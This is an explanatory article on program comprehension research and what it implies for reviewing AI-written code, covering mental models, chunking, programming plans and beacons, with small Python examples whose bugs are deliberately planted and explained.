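# Program comprehension research and the expertise needed to review AI-written code

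## What program comprehension is and what a code reviewer has to know

Program comprehension means working out what a program does, how it does it and why its makers built it that way. Researchers have studied it since the 1970s, mostly by giving programmers code and testing how well they understood it. It matters more now that AI systems write much of the code programmers used to write, because someone still has to judge that code before it is used. The best reviewers today generally spent years writing code. If writing code made them good at reading it, it is unclear where the next reviewers will come from once AI does the writing.

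### How far the work has moved from writing to reviewing

Code review is the examination of a proposed change to a program, normally before a team accepts it. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from an engineering analytics company, covering 718 firms, to compare firms that adopted AI tools early with those that adopted them late or never. In the paper's August version, coding agents (AI systems that edit files and run commands to complete programming tasks) raised lines of code added by 30% and changes submitted for review by 23%, but finished work did not rise by a statistically significant amount. The extra code accumulated at review, where each change took longer, drew more comments and more often needed revision. *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (Woodruff, 2026) reports from the paper's November update that, after firms adopted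 agents, labour spent on coding fell by an estimated 22.7% while labour spent on review rose by 43.4%.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human ones. A vendor of AI review tools sponsored the survey, so the numbers deserve some caution. Users of OpenAI's agent Codex also appear to be delegating larger tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the share of individual users who had delegated at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

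Not every dataset shows programmers writing less. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers across 103 code repositories and found that their coding effort stayed stable after agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in comparison repositories without agents. This is nearly the opposite of the slower, more heavily commented reviews in Chen and Stratton's firms. The populations differ, and Woodruff suspects that firms that pay to measure their engineering are more disciplined than most. The evidence that review work has grown in such firms looks fairly solid, but it is unsettled whether reviewers in general now read more or less carefully.

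Developers spent much of their time reading code even before AI began writing it. Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner (2022), in *40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments*, cite earlier estimates that developers spend 30 to 70% of their working time understanding code, and Qiao and Haque (2025), in *Comprehension-Performance Gap in GenAI-Assisted Brownfield Programming*, cite earlier figures of 52 to 70%. The first range is probably wide because researchers disagree about what to count. It is hard to tell when a programmer with a file open has stopped reading and begun to plan.

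### A small change under review

Source code is the text of a program, in a programming language such as Python. Programmers divide it into functions, which are named pieces of code that each do one job, usually by working on some input and returning a result. This function works out what a customer of an online shop owes:

```
def order_total(prices, discount):
    total = 0
    for price in prices:
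        total = total + price
    return total * (1 - discount)
```

The top line gives the function's name and its two inputs, a list of prices and a discount. The middle lines start a total at zero and add each price to it. The last line takes off the discount and returns the result. For two items at 30 and 10 euros and a discount of 0.1 (10%), the function returns 36 euros.

Suppose the shop decides to charge 5 euros for delivery on orders under 50 euros. A programmer, or a coding agent, proposes two new lines just above the last one:

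```
    if total < 50:
        total = total + 5
```

A code change is a set of additions and deletions like this, often spread over many files. The reviewer typically sees the altered lines with a short description, and accepts the change or asks for revisions. These two lines run without error and add a delivery charge to small orders, so the customer above now pays 40.50 euros. But they add the charge before applying the discount, so the customer gets 10% off delivery as well. If the shop meant to discount only the goods, the customer should pay 41 euros, and the code doesn't show which the shop intended.

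### Three kinds of knowledge

To see the problem, a reviewer needs general programming knowledge, such as what a loop does and why the order of lines matters. The reviewer also needs to know this particular program. If the refunds page also uses `order_total`, the change will alter refunds, and a reviewer who looks only at the two new lines won't find out. Finally, the reviewer needs to know what the change is meant to achieve, including the shop's rule on discounts and delivery and whether the 50-euro threshold applies before or after the discount.

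Researchers describe such knowledge as a set of mental models. A mental model is a person's internal representation of something, which the person uses to explain what it does and predict what it will do next. It may be partial or wrong. *Synthesizing Research on Programmers' Mental Models of Programs, Tasks and Concepts* (Heinonen, Lehtelä and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 187 works and found studies of programmers' models of programs, tasks and concepts, which correspond closely to the three kinds of knowledge above. Some researchers count the program being modified as part of the programmer's model of the task, while others treat it as a separate model. Research on models of programming concepts comes mainly from computer science education, so it mostly describes students.

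Working programmers have the most trouble with knowledge that the code does not contain. In a study by LaToza and Brad Myers, developers reported questions that they found hard to answer. LaToza later grouped these questions in *Theories of Program Comprehension in the Age of LLMs*, a talk on large language models (the technology behind coding agents). The largest group, with 42 reports, concerns rationale, meaning why someone wrote the code this way and whether an oddity was deliberate. Another 32 concern what the code is for and how it works, and 21 concern the implications of a change for security, performance or other people's programs. Developers who cannot find an answer often guess. In one of LaToza's cases, a developer thought certain calls to a piece of code were redundant, but the program needed them in several situations the developer had not considered.

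### Understanding one program and being good at reading programs

Understanding of a program is knowledge of that particular program, whereas reading expertise is the general ability to understand and judge unfamiliar programs. They are easy to confuse because experienced people usually have both. Someone who has looked after the shop's code for ten years knows that the refund page uses `order_total`. They can't use that fact in a new job at a hospital, but they can still use their habit of checking what happens before and after a discount.

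LaToza illustrates expertise with several developers who read the same function in an existing program. After 38 minutes of work, 10 of them on that function, one less experienced developer could say that it computed a line number and announced an event, but not what it changed. Another gave a long, mostly step-by-step account after 51 minutes. An experienced developer said after one minute, "Well, this is just updating a cache". (A cache stores results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again.) The experienced developer recognised a familiar kind of code. Research on chunks and plans studies this kind of recognition.

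In firms, though, review depends heavily on understanding the particular program. According to Woodruff's account of the November update, people already familiar with the code carried out 82.8% of reviews. The figure doesn't show how they became familiar with it or how well they would review unfamiliar code.

Understanding a particular program is different from being able to read code in general, and an experiment may measure only the first. If researchers let people build something with AI help for an afternoon and then quiz them on it, the quiz measures how well they understand that program. Participants might score poorly only because they did not bother to read code they could have understood. To find out whether years of delegating the writing make people worse at reading code, researchers would have to test the same people, or comparable ones, on unfamiliar code much later.

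There are three competing views on the future of expertise in reading code. The first is that writing code is essential to gaining this expertise, because only people who have built programs and seen them fail learn what to look for. The second is that guided reading can be enough if learners get well-chosen code and feedback on their judgements. The third is that people will soon not need to read code at all. LaToza considers a partial version of this third view, in which small expert teams build the difficult components and everyone else generates short-lived applications on top of them.

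### How researchers measure comprehension

Nobody can observe a mental model directly, so researchers set a task and infer understanding from the result. Wyrich and colleagues mapped 95 experiments published between 1979 and 2019. The table lists some of the tasks, with their counts of how many experiments used each. An experiment could use more than one task.

| Task | Experiments | The same task applied to the shop's code |
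|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about the code | 33 | Which values can `discount` hold? |
| Work out the output | 26 | What is the result for prices of 30 and 10? |
| Summarise the code | 22 | Say in a sentence what the function does |
| Recall the code | 7 | Write the function out from memory |
| Find a fault | 7 | Notice that the discount also reduces the delivery charge |
| Fix a fault | 3 | Move the delivery charge below the discount |
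| Extend the code | 3 | Add a higher charge for deliveries abroad |
| Judge whether the code is correct | 1 | Accept the change or send it back |

Wyrich and colleagues are sceptical of recall as a measure of comprehension. It is reasonable to expect that a reader who understands how a program fits together will find it easier to reproduce, but a person can recite code without knowing what it is for, or know exactly what it is for without remembering the lines. Poor recall may also reflect unconventional code rather than code that is hard to understand.

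Questions can test comprehension in more depth, but they cover only what the researcher thought to ask. Qiao and Haque covered a wide range by asking participants what a file's functions were for, which files a new error message would affect, where to look for a given bug, and how the application would behave without a certain piece of code. In many other experiments, researchers don't explain which parts of a mental model their questions cover.

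Working out a program's output normally requires tracing, which means following the program by hand, step by step, and recording the values of its variables. Tracing is a good check that a reader knows what each statement does, but a patient reader could still arrive at 40.50 without realising that the number is a price. In 15 of the 95 experiments, the researchers made participants read line by line, for instance by disguising names or removing comments, which also removed much of what tells a reader the purpose of the code.

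Finding faults is closer to a reviewer's job. Wyrich and colleagues describe an experiment in which Johannes Hofmeister and others timed professional developers looking for a defect in short pieces of code. The developers were faster when names were whole words than when they were letters or abbreviations. But a reader can sometimes spot a mistake from one suspicious line and understand little of the rest. Someone who understands the code well may also miss the one fault the researchers chose.

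Fixing or extending code takes problem-solving as well as comprehension, so a failure might come from either. With AI help, a programmer may also succeed without understanding the code. Qiao and Haque had 18 graduate students add features to a 3,818-line web application with and without the AI assistant GitHub Copilot. With Copilot, the students finished faster and passed more tests, but they scored no better on questions about the application, and the researchers found no correlation between these scores and performance on the tasks. Eighteen people are too few to rule out a correlation, and everyone worked without Copilot first. Even so, the result is a good reason not to treat working code as evidence that its author understands it.

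Time alone is a weak measure of understanding, since a reader can be fast because the code is clear or because they gave up early. Researchers usually assume that a faster correct answer shows better understanding, and 23 experiments in the mapping paired time with correctness. Self-ratings, like those behind the 26% in Kerner's survey, are even easier to collect, but they measure confidence.

### Why the results are hard to combine

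Wyrich and colleagues found no two designs alike among the 95 studies they reviewed. Seventy experiments measured correctness, but correctness could mean the share of questions answered correctly, the number of statements recalled, the number of failed attempts before a right answer, or a grade for a spoken explanation. Most papers did not define comprehension, so in effect it meant whatever the task measured. Very few researchers based their tasks on a theory of how people understand code, although several had existed since the 1980s.

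The choice of participants and code also limits the findings. The median experiment had 34 participants, and in just over half of the papers, all participants were students. Of the 25 experiments that gave separate groups different conditions, only six balanced the groups by experience or skill. In the other 19, differences between the groups' results may reflect the people rather than the conditions. Researchers often wrote the code themselves and kept it short. One team used pieces of 3 to 24 lines, and another aimed for 30 to 70. Only three experiments used proprietary code from industry.

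The mapping covers one style of reading, in which people build up meaning from individual lines, and it stops before AI-generated code became common. None of the 95 experiments tested the effects of understanding code, such as better decisions about changes. People who score well on these tasks may plausibly also make good reviewers, but in this research that is an assumption.

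## How experts hold code in memory as chunks and plans

In LaToza's example, the developer who took one minute to say that a function was updating a cache had presumably seen many similar functions before. Psychologists explain this kind of recognition by chunking. A chunk is several pieces of information that a person holds in memory as one familiar unit.

### How chunking works

People can keep only a few things in mind at once. The psychologist George Miller put the limit at about seven, give or take two. But what counts as one thing depends on what the person already knows. When new material matches a pattern the person has met many times and stored in long-term memory, they can hold the whole pattern as a single item, which leaves room for others.

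A beginner reading the shop's `order_total` function has to hold the three lines that produce the total in memory as separate instructions and work out how they relate. An experienced programmer recognizes a sum and can remember it as "add up the prices". The last line becomes "take off the discount", and the two together become "work out what the customer owes". In *Program Comprehension During Software Maintenance and Evolution*, von Mayrhauser and Vans describe how a label replaces the detail beneath it and can then become part of a larger chunk. A reader can get from single statements to a whole operating system in a few such steps.

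William Chase and Herbert Simon's 1973 chess study became the model for experiments on chunks in code. They showed players a board for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild the position from memory. Strong players did far better than weak ones when the position came from a real game, but lost most of their advantage when the pieces were placed at random. They had learned common arrangements of attack and defence, which random boards rarely contain, rather than having better memories in general.

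### Remembering ordered and shuffled programs

*Exploratory Experiments in Programmer Behavior* (Shneiderman, 1976) tested the same idea on 79 people, using FORTRAN, an early programming language. Everyone memorised two short listings, a working program and the shuffled lines of a different program. They had three minutes to study each listing and four minutes to write it out. A line counted only if it was exactly right and in roughly the right place.

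| Group | People | Lines recalled from the working program (of 20) | Lines recalled from the shuffled program (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No FORTRAN experience | 42 | 7.1 | 4.1 |
| Finishing a first FORTRAN course | 10 | 10.2 | 4.6 |
| Taking further computer science courses | 18 | 12.7 | 5.4 |
| Graduate students and faculty | 9 | 17.3 | 6.4 |

The most experienced group recalled ten more lines of the working program than the people with no experience, but only about two more of the shuffled one. The seventeen lines they recalled are well past Miller's limit if each line is a separate item, so they must have held several lines as one. Recall is a doubtful measure of comprehension, but the argument here rests on the contrast between the two listings. Better memory or more effort alone should have given the experienced group about the same advantage on both.

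Critics objected that the two programs differed in content and length, so Shneiderman ran a second test in 1975 with a single 74-line program, shown in working or shuffled order. Sixteen experienced graduate students, eight per version, recalled an average of 24.8 lines of the working version and 18.9 of the shuffled one. Sixteen non-programmers averaged 13.1 and 10.1, a difference that was not statistically significant. The result supports chunking, but less strongly than the original test did. Even with the lines shuffled, the experienced students recalled nearly twice as many as the non-programmers, so much of their advantage came from something other than the program's order. Shneiderman suspected that people had raised their scores by writing out the many near-identical lines.

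In *Knowledge Organization and Skill Differences in Computer Programmers*, McKeithen, Reitman and colleagues (1981) tested which lines of a 31-line program people remembered. The participants were 24 beginners, 23 people who had just finished a first course in the program's language, ALGOL W, and six experts who taught it. About half of each group saw the lines in scrambled order. Everyone had five attempts, each with two minutes to study the program and three to write down what they remembered. On the last attempt at the normal version, the experts recalled an average of about 18 lines, the middle group 13 and the beginners 7, based on adding up the line-by-line results. Experts and beginners did not differ significantly on the scrambled version.

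People at every level remembered short lines, such as the word that opens the program. But all three experts who saw the normal version, and ten of the twelve people in the middle group, recalled the start of a loop that reads in a table of numbers, while none of the twelve beginners did. Two of the three experts also recalled the central line of a later step that swaps pairs of values, compared with one person in the middle group and no beginners. This fits the idea that people remember the patterns they have used most. However, with only three experts per version, one unusual person could have changed these figures considerably.

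In a second experiment, McKeithen and colleagues asked 22 people to learn 21 of the language's keywords and recite them 25 times. They treated words that a person always recited together as a chunk. Beginners grouped words by first letter or length, or made them into short stories such as "true is real then false". People who had finished the course used some of these methods along with programming groups like "if, then, else". The experts based their groupings on the programming language, and their groupings closely resembled one another.

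Beth Adelson found a similar difference with whole lines of code. The *Extended Online Appendix* to a systematic review of this research reports that in Adelson's 1981 study, people saw lines one at a time in random order and then tried to recall them. Novices grouped the lines by grammatical form, while experts grouped them by what each line did in a program. In the shop's function, a novice might remember `total = 0` with other lines that set a value, while an expert would remember it with the loop that needs it.

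Later work suggests that chunk size separates professionals from students better than the amount recalled does. Freeman's *The Organization and Character of Programmers' Knowledge Concerning Software Bugs* studied six professional programmers, ten undergraduates and nine people with no experience. It found no significant difference between professionals and students in the quantity, quality or speed of recall, but the professionals recalled items in significantly larger groups.

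### Programming plans and rules of discourse

Recall experiments show that experts group lines of code together, but not what kind of knowledge lets them do so. In *Empirical Studies of Programming Knowledge* (1984), Soloway and Ehrlich proposed that experts have two kinds. Programming plans are standard pieces of code for common goals, such as keeping a running total. Rules of discourse are the conventions programmers follow when combining plans into programs, and readers rely on them much as listeners rely on a speaker to stay on the subject.

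One such rule is that a variable's name should reflect what it holds. Von Mayrhauser and Vans list several others. A program shouldn't contain code that serves no purpose or test for a condition that can never be true. A piece of code shouldn't do two jobs in a way that is hard to see. A computer can still run a program that breaks these rules, so they matter only to human readers.

Soloway and Ehrlich tested the proposal with programs that followed the usual plans and rules and programs that did not. In one task, they left a line blank and asked novice and expert programmers to fill it in. Nobody told the participants what the program was for, so their answers showed what they expected to find. In another task, programmers studied a program and then wrote it out word for word from memory. Experts did significantly better with the conventional programs than with the unconventional ones. Unconventional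 programs are a better test than shuffled ones because shuffled code makes no sense to anyone, while an unconventional program can still make sense to a reader who works through it.

### A loop that finds a maximum

A plan for finding the largest item in a list keeps the best value so far and replaces it whenever a larger one turns up. The shop might use it to find the dearest item in an order:

```
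def highest_price(prices):
    highest = 0
    for price in prices:
        if price > highest:
            highest = price
    return highest
```

For prices of 30, 10 and 45 euros, the function returns 45. An expert is likely to read the whole function, correctly in this case, as "find the maximum" and move on.

Now suppose the author keeps the names but changes the starting value and the comparison:

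```
def highest_price(prices):
    highest = 1000000
    for price in prices:
        if price < highest:
            highest = price
    return highest
```

This returns 10. It follows an ordinary plan for finding a minimum, but it breaks the rule that a variable's name should fit what it holds. An expert who trusts the names will assume a maximum and may not notice that the comparison points the other way. If the comparison sign were missing, as in Soloway and Ehrlich's task, that expert would probably put in "greater than", and the function would then return a million for any normal order. An expert who noticed the million first might guess correctly. A wrong name may well do more harm here than a meaningless one like `x`. The *Extended Online Appendix* summarises a study by Teasley in which nonsense names hindered novices but had no effect on experienced programmers.

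A wrong starting value can be harder to notice. Suppose the shop also sells frozen food, and someone adapts the original loop to report the warmest reading from a freezer:

```
def highest_temperature(readings):
    highest = 0
    for reading in readings:
        if reading > highest:
            highest = reading
    return highest
```

For readings of −21, −18 and −20 degrees, the function returns 0, because no reading is greater than the starting value, 0. The names are accurate and the comparison is right. An expert who recognises the plan will tend to assume that the starting value is lower than anything in the list, which was true of prices. Starting from the first reading would fix the fault.

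### How well plans have held up

Later researchers mostly confirmed that experts use plans, with important qualifications. The *Extended Online Appendix* describes two studies that Davies published in 1990. In one, people chose as quickly as they could between fragments of code that might complete a program. Some fragments fitted the usual plans or rules of discourse, and others violated them. Experts and intermediate programmers used plans, though the intermediates could not access them as easily, and novices did not have them. Only the experts used the rules of discourse. Programmers apparently learn common pieces of code before they learn how other programmers expect the pieces to be combined.

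Davies's other study compared programmers with similar amounts of programming experience, some of whom also had experience of program design. Those with design experience used highlighting that marked a program's plans when they looked for related faults, and they recalled more of the plans afterwards. Davies concluded that plans are not necessarily a characteristic of expertise, since their use seemed to depend on training in design rather than on programming experience alone.

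There is less agreement on whether plans carry over from one programming language to another. According to the summaries in the same appendix, Gilmore and Green found that plans are specific to a language. Robertson and Yu asked FORTRAN and Pascal programmers to divide programs into parts and sort them by how they worked, and found that both groups could use structures that did not depend on the language. Both findings may be right if experts know, for example, a general method for finding a maximum as well as how it usually looks in the languages they use. Vessey confirmed that experts recall more than novices but found that their knowledge varied a great deal from person to person. Experts are therefore unlikely to all share one standard set of plans, although the ALGOL W teachers McKeithen studied organised the language's keywords in much the same way.

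### What experts can miss

Chunking saves effort by letting a reader ignore detail, so it should be a disadvantage when the detail matters. Adelson found signs of this in 1984. Experts and novices studied programs or flow charts and then answered questions about them. The experts formed an abstract picture of what the program did, while the novices formed a concrete picture of how it worked. The experts did better on ordinary tasks with well-written code, but novices sometimes beat them on unnatural tasks, according to Lister, Simon and colleagues in *Not Seeing the Forest for the Trees*. *Expertise as mental set*, a paper on how knowledge can hinder problem solving, also cites Adelson for the finding that experts were worse than novices at recognising programs they had analysed.

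Experts in other fields show the same weakness. *Expertise as mental set* reports that radiologists remember the unusual features of X-rays better than novices do but are noticeably worse at recognising normal X-rays they have seen. *A demonstration of the costs and benefits of expertise in recognition memory* (Arkes and Freedman, 1984) proposes an explanation. Experts infer items that ought to be there, which usually helps their memory, but they may then confuse the inferred items with real ones. In the freezer example, a reviewer might later be quite sure of having seen a sensible starting value.

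This does not show that novices make better reviewers. Remembering a program's details is different from examining them while the code is on the screen, and Adelson's less natural tasks may have favoured the way novices already read. An expert can always slow down and trace the code, but it is hard to know when to do so.

Lister and colleagues saw experts fail to slow down in a task close to code review. They asked eight computer science educators to think aloud while working out the result of a loop. The loop counts the numbers that two sorted lists have in common, starting from the end, but it stops before comparing the first item of each list. The lists share three numbers, but the loop counts only two. Five of the educators based their answer on what they inferred the code was for, and two of those five missed the early stop.

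Of the 615 students who had answered the same question earlier, 65% were right and 21% chose three as the answer, possibly because some had also seen the code's purpose and trusted it. Students who thought aloud mostly traced the loop by hand, which is slower but makes the early stop harder to miss. Eight programming educators are too few to give an error rate, and three of the five who relied on the purpose still got the answer right. But the educators were reading a short piece of code and had nothing else to do.

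Lister and colleagues also wrote a version of the question in which the reader is told what the code should do and that its answer is wrong, and is asked to find the faulty line. Reviewers are seldom told that there is a fault to find. Lister and colleagues advise students to pay attention to boundary conditions, such as what happens at the first and last items, and this seems just as useful for experienced reviewers. In both the freezer function and the counting loop, the overall plan is right and the fault is at a boundary. A reviewer who has just recognised a familiar plan therefore has good reason to check where it starts, where it stops and the direction of its comparisons.

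### What the studies leave open about learning

Researchers in this tradition compared people with more and less experience at a single point in time and did not follow anyone from novice to expert, so some of the difference may come from who stays in programming. The comparisons also do not separate experience in reading code from experience in writing it. Shneiderman sorted people mainly by the courses they had taken. McKeithen and colleagues report that their experts had over 2,000 hours of general programming experience, but do not divide it into hours spent writing code, reading it and correcting students' work. All of these experts had almost certainly done a great deal of each.

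The experiments show that experts have plans, but are compatible with several accounts of how they acquired them. Heinonen and colleagues describe a theory in which programmers accumulate recurring patterns through experience and instruction, which covers reading as well as writing. Rist's *Focus and learning in program design* tracked novices developing plans as they wrote programs, so writing is evidently one way to acquire them. Testing whether reading alone is enough would require people who had read a great deal of code but written very little, and such people were hard to find before AI began writing code.

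## How experts read from expectation, using beacons

Research on chunks and plans describes what experts know, but an expert reading an unfamiliar program still has to work out which plan applies. In a 1983 paper, Ruven Brooks proposed that readers first form an expectation of what the program does and then look for code that confirms it. Researchers call this top-down comprehension. Readers look for beacons, which are pieces of code that signal a familiar structure or operation. For example, a swap of two values inside a loop suggests that the program is sorting something.

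### Brooks's cycle of guessing and checking

Brooks began with the idea that programmers write a program by translating a problem in the world into code, usually through several fields of knowledge in between. Von Mayrhauser and Vans give the example of a program that manages stock. Its programmer has to know about inventories, accounting (because the cost of an item includes overheads such as storage), mathematics and a programming language. For Brooks, understanding a program means reconstructing the links between the fields involved.

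Tiemens (1989) sets out the steps in *Cognitive Models of Program Comprehension*. The reader makes a rough guess about the whole program as soon as they learn anything about its purpose, and the program's name is often enough. Someone who opens a file called `invoices` in the shop's code will guess that it produces invoices. This step depends mostly on knowledge of the subject, since a person who has never seen an invoice could guess little from the name.

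The first guess leads to narrower ones. A reader who thinks a program produces invoices might guess that it looks up an order, works out the tax and lays out a page. To make these guesses, the reader needs to know what invoices contain and how programmers usually divide up such work. Readers don't check every guess. Someone fixing a crooked column will pursue the guess about layout and may never look at the tax calculation.

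Eventually the reader makes a guess specific enough to check against the code, such as "this part sorts the items by price". They then scan for beacons, which takes knowledge of programming plans and of the language. They may also notice strong beacons for something else and base later guesses on them. Once satisfied with a guess, the reader links it to particular lines, treats those lines as explained and returns to a guess that is still open. Understanding is complete when every guess is linked to code and all the code is explained.

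A beacon can also start the process. O'Brien (2003), in *Software Comprehension*, describes readers who scan code without a definite guess, come across a beacon, suspect a particular plan and then search for the rest of it.

Von Mayrhauser and Vans list three ways a guess can fail: the reader can't find code to support it, one piece of code fits several guesses, or some code fits none. The reader should then try a different guess or reconsider what the code does. But according to Tiemens, people can rarely think of many alternatives, so they tend to keep reinterpreting the code to fit the guess they have. For example, if a program prints numbers in ascending order, a reader is unlikely to stop believing that it sorts them just because they haven't found a sort yet. Von Mayrhauser and Vans report that experts discard questionable guesses much faster than novices do, but this helps only if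 the reader has seen a reason to question the guess.

Observations of working programmers support much of Brooks's theory. The *Extended Online Appendix* describes a 1991 study in which Koenemann and Robertson recorded experienced programmers thinking aloud as they modified a program. The programmers read mainly top-down, but worked up from individual statements when a guess failed, when they had no guess, or when the code was directly relevant to their change. In a 1998 study by Shaft and Vessey, some professionals read top-down when they knew the subject of the program and bottom-up when they didn't, while others used the same approach in both cases. Brooks's theory therefore seems to describe how programmers read code about familiar subjects better than how they read code in general.

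### A binary search that looks right

Suppose the shop keeps its order numbers in ascending order and wants to find one quickly. The usual method is a binary search, which looks at the middle number, discards the half of the list that cannot contain the wanted number, and repeats the process on the other half. This function should return the position of the wanted number, or −1 if the list does not contain it:

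```
def binary_search(numbers, wanted):
    low = 0
    high = len(numbers) - 1
    while low < high:
        mid = (low + high) // 2
        if numbers[mid] == wanted:
            return mid
        if numbers[mid] < wanted:
            low = mid + 1
        else:
            high = mid - 1
    return -1
```

The variables `low` and `high` mark the two ends of the part still to be searched. Python counts positions from 0, and `//` divides and rounds down.

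An expert could probably go through Brooks's whole cycle here in a few seconds. The first guess comes from the name. Anyone who knows the method will then expect two limits, a midpoint and a step that discards half the list, and find a beacon for each.

| Beacon | What an expert is likely to conclude |
|---|---|
| The name `binary_search` | The function carries out a binary search |
| `low = 0` and `high = len(numbers) - 1` | The search begins with the whole list |
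| `mid = (low + high) // 2` | Each round looks at the middle number |
| `low = mid + 1` and `high = mid - 1` | Each round discards the half that cannot contain the number |
| `return -1` after the loop | The number is not in the list |

The expert accepts the function because it meets every expectation, but it has a bug. The loop runs only while `low` is less than `high`, so it stops when they are equal, with one order number still unchecked. If the shop is looking for that number, the function returns −1 and the order appears not to exist. Changing `<` to `<=` would fix it. The faulty line doesn't look odd because some correct versions of binary search use `low < high`, with different rules for moving the limits.

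### Wiedenbeck's experiments

Susan Wiedenbeck tested whether experts pay special attention to beacons. In her 1986 experiment, which Tiemens describes, experts and novices studied a program briefly and then wrote down what they remembered. She assumed people would best remember the lines that mattered most to their understanding.

| Group | Beacon lines recalled | Other lines recalled |
|---|---|---|
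| Experts | 77% | 47% |
| Novices | 13% | 30% |

The experts recalled significantly more of the beacon lines than of the other lines, and significantly more of the beacon lines than the novices did. The novices recalled more of the other lines than of the beacon lines, but the difference was not statistically significant. It can be explained by their tendency to remember the program from the top, since many of the beacons were deep inside it. The other lines also included easy ones, such as "begin" and "end".

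Experts sometimes remembered only the general kind of beacon. They knew they had seen a sort, but not that it was a shellsort, a specific sorting method. Recognizing a sort is enough to say what a program is for, but not whether it follows the method correctly.

The *Extended Online Appendix* summarises a series of experiments published by Wiedenbeck in 1991. Novices and advanced programmers studied programs with their beacons intact or disguised, then described what each program did, rated their confidence and recalled the code. Beacons helped mainly at the start, by reducing how closely people had to study the code and how much of it they had to run in their heads. Advanced programmers used beacons better than novices did and relied on them more.

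In another of these experiments, some programs contained a false beacon, a feature that normally signals an operation the program does not perform. False beacons tended to mislead people about what the program did. For example, a swap inside a loop could mislead readers of a program that reverses a list, because reversing also swaps values. For this reason, Tiemens treats the link between a beacon and its meaning as probabilistic. The binary search is slightly different. Its beacons correctly indicate the method the author was trying to use, and they mislead only readers who take them as evidence that the attempt succeeded.

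Researchers had chosen the beacons in these early studies by expert intuition. In *The Roles Beacons Play in Comprehension for Novice and Expert Programmers*, Crosby, Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (2002) tried to find out which lines programmers themselves treat as beacons. They asked 45 students and faculty members to rate, on a six-point scale, how likely individual lines were to come from a binary search program. The line containing the function's name scored highest. Novices barely distinguished between lines.

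In a second experiment, 15 intermediate and 15 advanced programmers saw single lines of code and chose which of three programs each came from. On the binary search lines, accuracy did not differ significantly (63% for intermediate programmers and 66% for advanced), but the advanced programmers answered significantly faster. People did best on the opening line and the line that returns the result. Both contained the word "binarysearch", so the task may have tested little more than reading. None of the binary search lines contained a loop condition, which is where the shop's function has its bug.

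### Names as beacons

Names are probably the beacons readers use most. *Code Beacons and the Cognitive Anchors of Code Comprehension* describes a 2006 study by Dawn Lawrie and colleagues that compared naming styles. Experienced programmers understood code about equally well with full words and with standard abbreviations, such as `cnt` for `count`. Names made of single letters, such as `pn` for `isPrimeNumber`, made comprehension significantly worse. Teasley, however, found that nonsense names did not affect experienced programmers, perhaps because they could recognise the programs in that study from their structure alone.

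Crosby and colleagues found signs that experts are cautious when variable names are uninformative. When the midpoint calculation was written with the variables `m`, `x` and `y`, advanced programmers rated it as less typical of a binary search than intermediates did, possibly because they knew that many other programs average two numbers. The same calculation received higher ratings when it was written with `mid`, `high` and `low`.

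A meaningful name can also misdescribe what the code does. In *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?*, Hansen, Goldstone and Lumsdaine (2013) asked 162 people to predict the exact output of ten short Python programs. One program started with the number 4 and made four calls to functions whose names suggested adding one or doubling. If the functions had done what their names suggested, the program would have printed 22. It printed 4, because each function changed only its own copy of the number and returned nothing.

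About half the participants got this wrong, although people with more Python experience were less likely to answer 22. Most participants were not experts. They had used Python for two years on average, and 94 of them for a year or less. Still, they had to work out an exact result, which should make people rely less on the names, whereas reviewers often read with a less definite question in mind.

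### Eye tracking and brain imaging

Recall and ratings show what people took from the code after reading it, while eye tracking records where they look as they read. In their third experiment, Crosby and colleagues tracked nine novices with one semester of programming and ten people with at least four years' experience as they read a binary search. After adjusting for the length of each part, they found that the experienced group looked most at complex statements, such as the midpoint calculation, whereas novices spread their attention more evenly.

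People who understood the program well also spent proportionally longer on comparisons. Crosby and colleagues call comparisons deceptive because they seem easy to understand, but it is hard to remember which way the sign points. This is a small hint that good readers don't stop at the most recognisable lines. The experienced readers also lingered on a condition that was unusual for a binary search, so an odd detail can attract attention, but the shop's `low < high` is not odd enough.

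Noone and Mooney (2019), in *Beacons and Novice Programming Comprehension*, used eye tracking to look for beacons as 24 experienced undergraduates worked out the output of short Java programs. They marked a part of the code as a possible beacon if most people who answered correctly spent much of their time looking at it. The candidates included conditions, the limits of nested loops and calculations inside loops. But working out a program's output requires looking at these parts, so long looks may just reflect the effort of calculating. The eye tracker was also a budget model.

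Brain imaging might show whether reading with beacons takes less effort. In *Measuring Neural Efficiency of Program Comprehension*, Siegmund, Peitek and colleagues (2017) scanned eight students and three professional programmers using functional magnetic resonance imaging, which estimates brain activity from blood oxygen. The participants first studied and recalled a set of short programs. In the scanner, they had 30 seconds to decide whether a piece of code did the same job as one they had studied. For comparison, they also worked out the output of other code whose names did not reveal its purpose. The two tasks activated largely the same brain areas, but activity was significantly lower when participants looked at code related to what they had studied.

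Siegmund and colleagues interpret the lower activity as less mental effort. This fits Brooks's theory, but recognising code studied shortly before is probably easier than calculating an output, with or without beacons. For a more direct test, they compared versions of the familiar programs with normal and scrambled names, and with normal and disrupted layout. Neither change made a significant difference.

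The 2017 paper's abstract nevertheless describes the results as confirming that beacons ease comprehension. *Neural Efficiency of Top-Down Program Comprehension* (Peitek, Siegmund and colleagues, 2018), a short summary of the same experiment, is more careful and reports no significant effect of beacons. This is weak evidence against beacons, because the experiment had only eleven participants, and they had just practised on the same programs. The scrambled version in the 2017 paper's example also keeps the names `sum` and `average`, which reveal much of what the code does. For now, the case for beacons rests mostly on the older behavioural experiments.

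### Why a beacon cannot show that code works

A beacon is evidence of what the author meant the code to do. For example, a function has the name `binary_search` and a midpoint calculation because its author set out to write a binary search. A mistake in the loop condition removes neither, so the faulty version has the same beacons as the correct one. A reader who checks only the beacons can't tell the two versions apart, however experienced they are.

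Some of what a reader needs to know may be outside the function. A binary search works only on a sorted list, and whether the shop's order numbers are sorted depends on code elsewhere. In *Delocalized Plans and Program Comprehension*, Letovsky and Soloway (1986) warn that programmers can misunderstand code when they rely on purely local clues.

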